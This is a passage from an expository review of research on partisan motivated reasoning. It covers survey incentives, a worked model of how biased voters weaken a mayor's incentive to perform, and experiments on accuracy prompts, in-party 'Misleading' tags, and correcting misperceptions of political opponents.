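Payment could also encourage people to give answers they don't believe. A Republican who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures may still give the official number if a researcher is paying for it. Graham and Yair avoided this problem by using bets, because people can see who is president in September without trusting the researcher. But a bet tests a related belief, not the original one. Someone could be certain that fraud decided the election and also certain that no court would reverse it. Similarly,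 a bet on whether the politician accused of bribery will be convicted would measure what supporters expect the court to do.

In *Expressive survey responding*, Malka and Adelman call the evidence that people answer surveys insincerely on divisive subjects "limited and ambiguous". They also dispute the hopeful conclusion that partisans who know the truth will act on it. In their view, people often use political facts as interchangeable reasons for a loyalty they already have, so a supporter who gives up one reason when a researcher pays for correct answers can find another and vote the same way.

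### How much of the gap is belief

The amount of real disagreement depends on which interpretation is right. The table uses Prior and colleagues' results for economic facts and the calculation above for the disputed political facts in the 2020 survey. It does not account for sampling error.

| If payment mainly | Gap in economic facts, 2004 and 2008 | Gap in disputed facts, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals what people already believed | About half is belief | At least two thirds is belief |
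| Makes people think harder | All is belief, but about half disappears on reflection | All is belief, and at least two thirds survives reflection |
| Rewards guessing the researcher's view | Between half and all is belief | Between two thirds and all is belief |

In the newer figures, therefore, most of the gap is belief under any of these interpretations. The first row could still be too high, because some people will turn down a dollar to give the answer that favors their party, and others are guessing.

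People can answer sincerely but hold the belief weakly. Someone who is 55% sure that an ally is innocent and someone who is 99% sure will both tell a pollster that the ally is innocent. About half of the people who told Graham and Yair that fraud decided the election were confident of it, and the rest thought it likely. If the same split holds among the 55% of Republicans who agreed when asked directly, only about a quarter of Republicans in the sample were confident. Even that share is unusually high for misinformation. In *Trump's Big Lie*, Graham argues that polls exaggerate belief in misinformation on most issues, because many people choose a false answer that sounds plausible without having believed it before.

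## What weakens the bias, and can voters still hold politicians to account?

Voters can keep politicians honest only if good conduct wins more votes than bad conduct. If partisans believe whatever suits them, a politician might conclude that conduct makes little difference. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022) examine this worry with a mathematical model of elections in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*. In their model, directional motives cause divergence, in which voters with different preferences hold different beliefs about the same politician, and desensitisation, in which voters' beliefs depend less on the politician's performance. They conclude that motivated reasoning harms accountability, mostly through desensitisation.

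### Why a mayor might stop trying

A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows the difference. A mayor chooses a level of effort, e, between 0 and 10, and the town's services improve to match. The town's voters form three equal blocs: the mayor's supporters, the mayor's opponents and a middle group. Each voter rates the mayor and votes for the mayor if that rating is higher than the challenger's. When choosing e, the mayor knows only that the challenger's rating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Winning gives the mayor 40 points, and effort subtracts e²/2 points.

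If every voter rates the mayor at exactly e, the chance of winning is e/10. One more unit of effort then raises that chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth 4 points to the mayor. Making that extra effort takes away about e points, so the mayor stops at an effort of 4.

Now suppose supporters rate the mayor 3 points too high and opponents 3 points too low. The blocs disagree by 6 points, but the middle group still decides the election, because the mayor has the supporters' votes whenever the middle group is satisfied. The chance of winning is still e/10, and the mayor still chooses 4.

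Desensitisation is different. Suppose the middle voters want to keep thinking of the mayor as average, so they rate the mayor halfway between 5 and the truth, at 2.5 + e/2. One more unit of effort now raises the chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 2 to the mayor. The mayor's effort falls from 4 to 2, even if everyone in town agrees about everything.

Vote totals can hide this difference. Suppose a mayor facing a challenger rated 5 raises effort from 4 to 6. In a town where voters are accurate, the mayor's vote share would rise from zero to 100%. In a town where the blocs diverge, it would rise from a third to two thirds. Votes in the divided town respond less to performance, yet the mayor loses at 4 and wins at 6 in both towns. Little and colleagues find that motivated reasoning always weakens the link between performance and vote share, but that a weaker link does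 not prove that accountability has suffered.

Divergence is harmless only while the voters who decide the election could vote either way. If supporters were a majority and rated the mayor 10 points too high, no challenger could win and the mayor would have no reason to work. Similarly, Hebbar and Langbort's reader with an identity weight of 0.6 never judges an ally corrupt, so the bribery story would not threaten a politician who answers only to such readers.

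Little's earlier formula explains the two effects. The distortion in a voter's opinion is v′ × σ², where v′ is the value to the voter of holding a slightly higher opinion and σ² is the voter's uncertainty. If v′ is constant, opinions shift by a fixed amount and still respond fully to performance. If v′ falls as the opinion rises, opinions respond less to performance. The middle voters in the example are in the second case, with σ² = 1 and v′ = 5 − x, where x is their rating.

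Little and colleagues also show that their model can be translated into standard ones, in which voters are fully Bayesian but have different preferences or information. A mayor's incentive to work depends on how votes respond to effort, whatever the reason for that response. The mayor has as little reason to work if voters ignore good evidence because they honestly distrust the local paper as if they ignore it to protect their pride. The cause still matters to anyone trying to make those voters more responsive.

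### Reminders to be accurate

In Hebbar and Langbort's model, rival partisans disagree less if they put more weight on accuracy, less weight on identity, or if the penalty for thinking well of an opponent is smaller. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on identity, they disagree whenever the probability of guilt falls within a range 37.5 percentage points wide. Raising the accuracy weight by 10% would narrow the range to 34 points, and halving the penalty instead would narrow it to 25.

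Paying people for correct answers raises the accuracy weight, but people aren't paid to be accurate when they read the news. In 2021, Pennycook and colleagues argued that many people share false news because they are not thinking about whether it is true. They proposed a cheaper method, the accuracy prompt, which asks people to judge whether one headline is accurate in the hope that they will keep the question in mind when they see others.

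In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested such a prompt in May 2021. Their main analysis covers 785 Americans who leaned towards a party and shared political content on Facebook or Twitter. Half of them first judged the accuracy of a single headline. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to share each of a set of true and false headlines.

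The prompt widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.14 points. About half of this came from people being more willing to share true headlines and half from their being less willing to share false ones. The effect was statistically significant on its own, but not after Calianos and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. They found no effect in a broader sample that included people who never share political news.

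The prompt also didn't change how important people thought accuracy was. This fits Pennycook's account, in which people already care about accuracy but forget to consider it. It fits less well with the idea that a prompt raises the accuracy weight. If attention is the problem, a prompt will have little effect on supporters who have thought hard about the bribery story and found reasons to reject it.

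*The Misleading count* (Pretus, Javeed and colleagues, 2024) cites other research showing that prompts have weak effects, especially among conservatives, Republicans and supporters of far-right parties. A general unwillingness to change their minds probably doesn't explain this, because *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026), a joint study by researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid, found only very small and inconsistent links between ideology and how people update their beliefs. The headlines themselves may matter more. A prompt helps only people who would recognise a falsehood if they stopped to think, and each side has heard some falsehoods so often that they sound true.

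### Criticism from one's own side

Pretus and colleagues tried to use party loyalty instead of reducing it. They ran three experiments with 1,709 Democratic and Republican voters in the United States and 804 Labour and Conservative voters in the United Kingdom. Participants saw invented social media posts in which leaders of their own party, such as Bernie Sanders for Democrats, made inaccurate claims about subjects like immigration. Some posts had a "Misleading" count next to the likes. Half the participants were told that it counted fellow partisans who had tagged the post as misleading, and the other half that it counted users in general.

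The table shows how much each measure reduced the number of people who were likely to share a post, across the three experiments.

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Misleading count from fellow partisans | 25% |
| Misleading count from users in general | 12% |
| Twitter's official "misleading" tag | 34% |
| Accuracy question on the post | 5% |

The 5% reduction from the accuracy question could easily be due to chance, even though the question appeared on the post itself, which made it harder to forget than an ordinary prompt. The official tag blocked normal sharing, so participants had to say whether they would make the effort to share the post another way, such as by screenshot. This makes the tag's 34% figure hard to compare with the others.

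The count worked on extreme partisans too. In the United States it worked better when it came from fellow partisans, but in the United Kingdom it made no clear difference who it came from. Pretus and colleagues suggest this is because British politics is less polarised.

This pattern fits Kahan's account, in which people believe what keeps them on good terms with their friends. If fellow Democrats have called a post misleading, sharing it no longer shows loyalty. But a truth-seeking Democrat would also learn more from a fellow Democrat's complaint than from a Republican's. Republicans will call a Democratic leader's post misleading whether or not it is, whereas Democrats have a reason to stay quiet, so their criticism has a higher likelihood ratio. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, and they measured what people would share, not what they believed.

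The researchers also supplied the critics. On a real platform, the count would be useful only if enough partisans tagged their own leaders' false posts and did not tag the true ones.

Some partisans may stay quiet because they overestimate how hostile their own side is. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by You and Lee, who found that partisans feel pressure to dislike the other party more than most of them would choose to. Correcting these exaggerated beliefs reduced both hostility and support for political violence. If friends' approval drives the bias, a supporter who learns that others in the party also doubt the accused politician risks less disapproval by believing the accusation.

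### Thinking of oneself as something else

People belong to many groups, so reminding them of one that has no stake in the news might reduce the weight they put on party. Wischnewski and Krämer (2020) tested this idea outside party politics in *I Reason Who I am?*. In the first of two experiments, 247 German university students read a factual article about domestic violence by women against their male partners, which the researchers expected women to find threatening. Before reading it, half answered four questions about university life, to make them think of themselves as students.

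Women trusted the article less than men did. The gap was 4.5 points on a scale from 16 to 80 without the questions and 2.1 with them. But women's ratings rose by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The questions did make women less angry about the article. A second experiment, on false information that flattered readers' own group, also found no change in how people judged that information.

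Telling people about the bias may work better than distracting them from it. *Social Identities Increase Susceptibility to Congruent Misinformation* reports some evidence that it helps to ask people to consider how their identities affect their judgement of information. A supporter of an accused politician might then ask how the story would look if the politician belonged to the other party.

### Liking opponents more

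If partisans disliked their opponents less, they should find it easier to think well of an opposing politician. Surveys give some support to this idea, because people who dislike the other party more are more likely to share false news about it. But dislike may not cause the sharing, since people who follow politics closely may do more of both.

Calianos and colleagues tested for a causal effect in the same experiment that tested their accuracy prompt. Before seeing any headlines, participants played two rounds of a game with a supposed member of the other party, who was really a computer program. The other player could give them money, which the experimenters tripled, and participants decided how much to return. Half received $8 in each round and half received nothing. They also heard that their party was one of the reasons for the other player's decision.

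Participants who received the money felt warmer towards the other party's voters and politicians, compared with their own, than participants who received nothing. Calianos and colleagues calculate that the difference would undo about seven years of the rise in hostility towards the other party's voters since 1980, and about six years of the rise towards its politicians. But the money had no measurable effect on sharing. Participants who received it were slightly more willing to share both true and false headlines, and the gap between their willingness to share true and false ones changed by less than 0.01 points.

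This result is less decisive than it looks, because the game changed feelings by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Given the margin of error, the game could have improved the gap between true and false headlines by up to 0.12 points. If effects grow in proportion, a change of a full standard deviation could improve it by up to 0.8 points, which would be large. The experiment shows that a friendly encounter does little to stop false news, but a much larger change in feeling might do more.

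Evidence on beliefs is also discouraging. Calianos and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Jenke used the same kind of game but measured belief in false claims instead of sharing. The game had no detectable effect on belief. Jenke estimated that lower hostility reduced belief, but the estimate relies on statistical assumptions that Calianos and colleagues consider doubtful. They also cite Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, who substantially reduced hostility in several ways but found no measurable effect on a range of political outcomes that surveys had linked to hostility.

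Even the changes in feeling tend to fade. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired strangers from opposing parties for video calls. Talking about their idea of a perfect day made people much less hostile to the other party, but the effect faded. Talking about why they supported their own party had no effect. Neither kind of conversation did much to change attitudes related to democratic accountability.

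Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* describes a review of 77 treatments from 25 earlier studies, including conversations with opponents and calls for civility from party leaders. The review found them largely ineffective. Its senior author, Sean Westwood, argues that such treatments cannot compete with politicians and media companies that win votes and viewers by stoking outrage.

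### Learning what opponents are really like

Partisans also hold false beliefs about the people who vote for the other party. PsyPost's *People tend to exaggerate the immorality of their political opponents* describes research in which Democrats thought that over 30% of Republicans approved of tax fraud, and Republicans thought that about 25% of Democrats did. When asked about their own views, under 5% of Republicans and under 3% of Democrats said they approved.

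Such beliefs could affect how people judge politicians even without an identity payoff. Suppose a Democrat assumes that Republican politicians are as likely to be corrupt as Republican voters are to approve of tax fraud. The bribery story raises the probability of guilt to 56% if the Democrat's prior is 30%, but to only 14% if it is 5%. Correcting the belief about voters from 30% to 5% would therefore remove most of the Democrat's suspicion of the politician. In the experiments PsyPost describes, corrections made people less likely to dehumanise their opponents and more willing to work with them, but these outcomes concern ordinary partisans, not politicians.

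Partisans also underestimate how willing their opponents are to listen. A team led by the psychologist André Mata at the University of Lisbon studied this in Portugal and Sweden, and published the results in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. The first two studies, with 198 people in Portugal and 402 in Sweden, compared people's ratings of their own willingness to hear contrary opinions with what others expected of them (Petrova 2026, *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals*). The four studies had 1,320 participants in total, and the underestimate was largest for supporters of parties people disliked (RexMolón, *Los votantes subestiman la apertura mental de sus rivales políticos*). People who learned that their opponents were more open than they had thought became more willing to talk to them.

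That could help with one cause of the bias. Bauer and colleagues found that partisans pay to avoid information from the other side, so a partisan who expects a fair hearing may also hear more of the evidence. But people probably overrate their own open-mindedness. Lilley and Wheaton found that people expected facts to change their minds much more than the facts did. If the participants in Mata's studies overrated themselves in the same way, their opponents' low expectations were partly right.

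Low expectations may also come from experience. *Closed-mindedness prevails and cascades in online political spaces* found that closed-mindedness is common in online political discussions and attracts closed-minded replies. Someone who knows the other party mainly from such discussions could reason well and still underestimate most of its voters.

Some misperceptions are larger on one side than the other. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) surveyed 500 Americans and found that Democrats underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products by about 1.5 standard deviations, while Republicans were wrong about Democrats by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also had chatbots play members of the other party. The chatbots expressed more extreme views than real partisans, but the Republican chatbot was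 still closer to Republicans' real views than Democrats' own beliefs were. An inaccurate correction can therefore still help if it is closer to the truth than what people already believe.

The framing of a correction can also affect whether it reduces hostility. Dolan (2026) reports in *Americans often fail to notice when Democrats and Republicans are moving* that showing people how both parties' opinions had moved in the same direction could soften hostility, but only if the correction did not dwell on the remaining gap. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) showed people charts of the other party's views. In their comments, most participants acknowledged that they had misjudged the other party. But accurate information about a party includes its extremists, and one participant remarked that some Democrats wanted to limit Republicans' voting.

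### What lasts

Corrections work best when a false belief is firmly held and supports other attitudes. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* that most beliefs about opponents don't meet these conditions. They surveyed 9,810 Americans repeatedly and found that people's estimates of how many opponents supported violence or undemocratic practices fluctuated between surveys, while their hostility stayed fairly stable. Such unstable beliefs are unlikely to sustain the hostility. Dias and colleagues conclude that, for many people, ordinary fluctuation would overwhelm the effect of a correction within a month.

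They also reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found weak evidence that corrections work. In their own experiments, with 2,846 people, they changed Americans' beliefs about the other party's members, those members' policy views and their support for undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on hostility or on people's own support for violence or undemocratic practices. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about violence and undemocratic practices. Westwood co-wrote the study by Dias and colleagues and two of the sceptical studies of hostility, so these results are not fully independent.

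Correcting people's beliefs about the other party's voters may also leave the source of those beliefs in place. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that people infer what those voters believe partly from what the party's politicians do. If so, learning that most of the voters disapprove of fraud would not change people's opinion of the politicians, and the next scandal would make people suspect the voters again.

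The researchers measured the effects of the accuracy prompts, the Misleading count and the questions about student life within a single session, so these effects may not last either. A platform could show the count on every post, so that people would not need to remember anything. It could also show a reminder about accuracy every day, but the reminder's effect is small even at first.

### What would make a mayor try harder

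Criticism from one's own side is the best-supported of the measures tested. The Misleading count had a much larger effect than the accuracy question on responses to false claims by leaders of the participants' own party. The Catalan experiment by Muñoz and colleagues also supports this, since supporters were less willing to vote for an accused mayor when their own party criticized the mayor.

Such criticism makes voters more responsive only if it depends on what the politician has done. Suppose a party disowns 60 of every 100 corrupt mayors and 10 of every 100 honest ones. Its condemnation then has a likelihood ratio of 6, twice that of the bribery story, and loyal supporters have no reason to dismiss it as a smear. Supporters learn nothing from a party that defends all its mayors, and little from one that disowns mayors whenever the polls turn against them. Parties have an interest in defending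 their own politicians, so a system that collects criticism from ordinary members may work better than waiting for the leadership to speak.

Clearer evidence about the politician could also help, even if voters' wishes stay the same. The middle voters in the mayor's town had an uncertainty of σ² = 1 and gave equal weight to the evidence and to their wish for an average mayor. If independent audits reduced their uncertainty to 1/3, their rating x would satisfy x − e = (5 − x)/3, which gives x = 1.25 + 0.75e. Each unit of effort would then raise the chance of winning by 7.5 points instead of 5, and the mayor's effort would rise from 2 to 3. The closest experimental support is Mayraz's finding that people's predictions of asset prices were less biased when the charts left them less uncertain. A direct test would be to conduct independent audits in randomly chosen towns before an election and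 measure how they changed voters' opinions and the next mayor's conduct.
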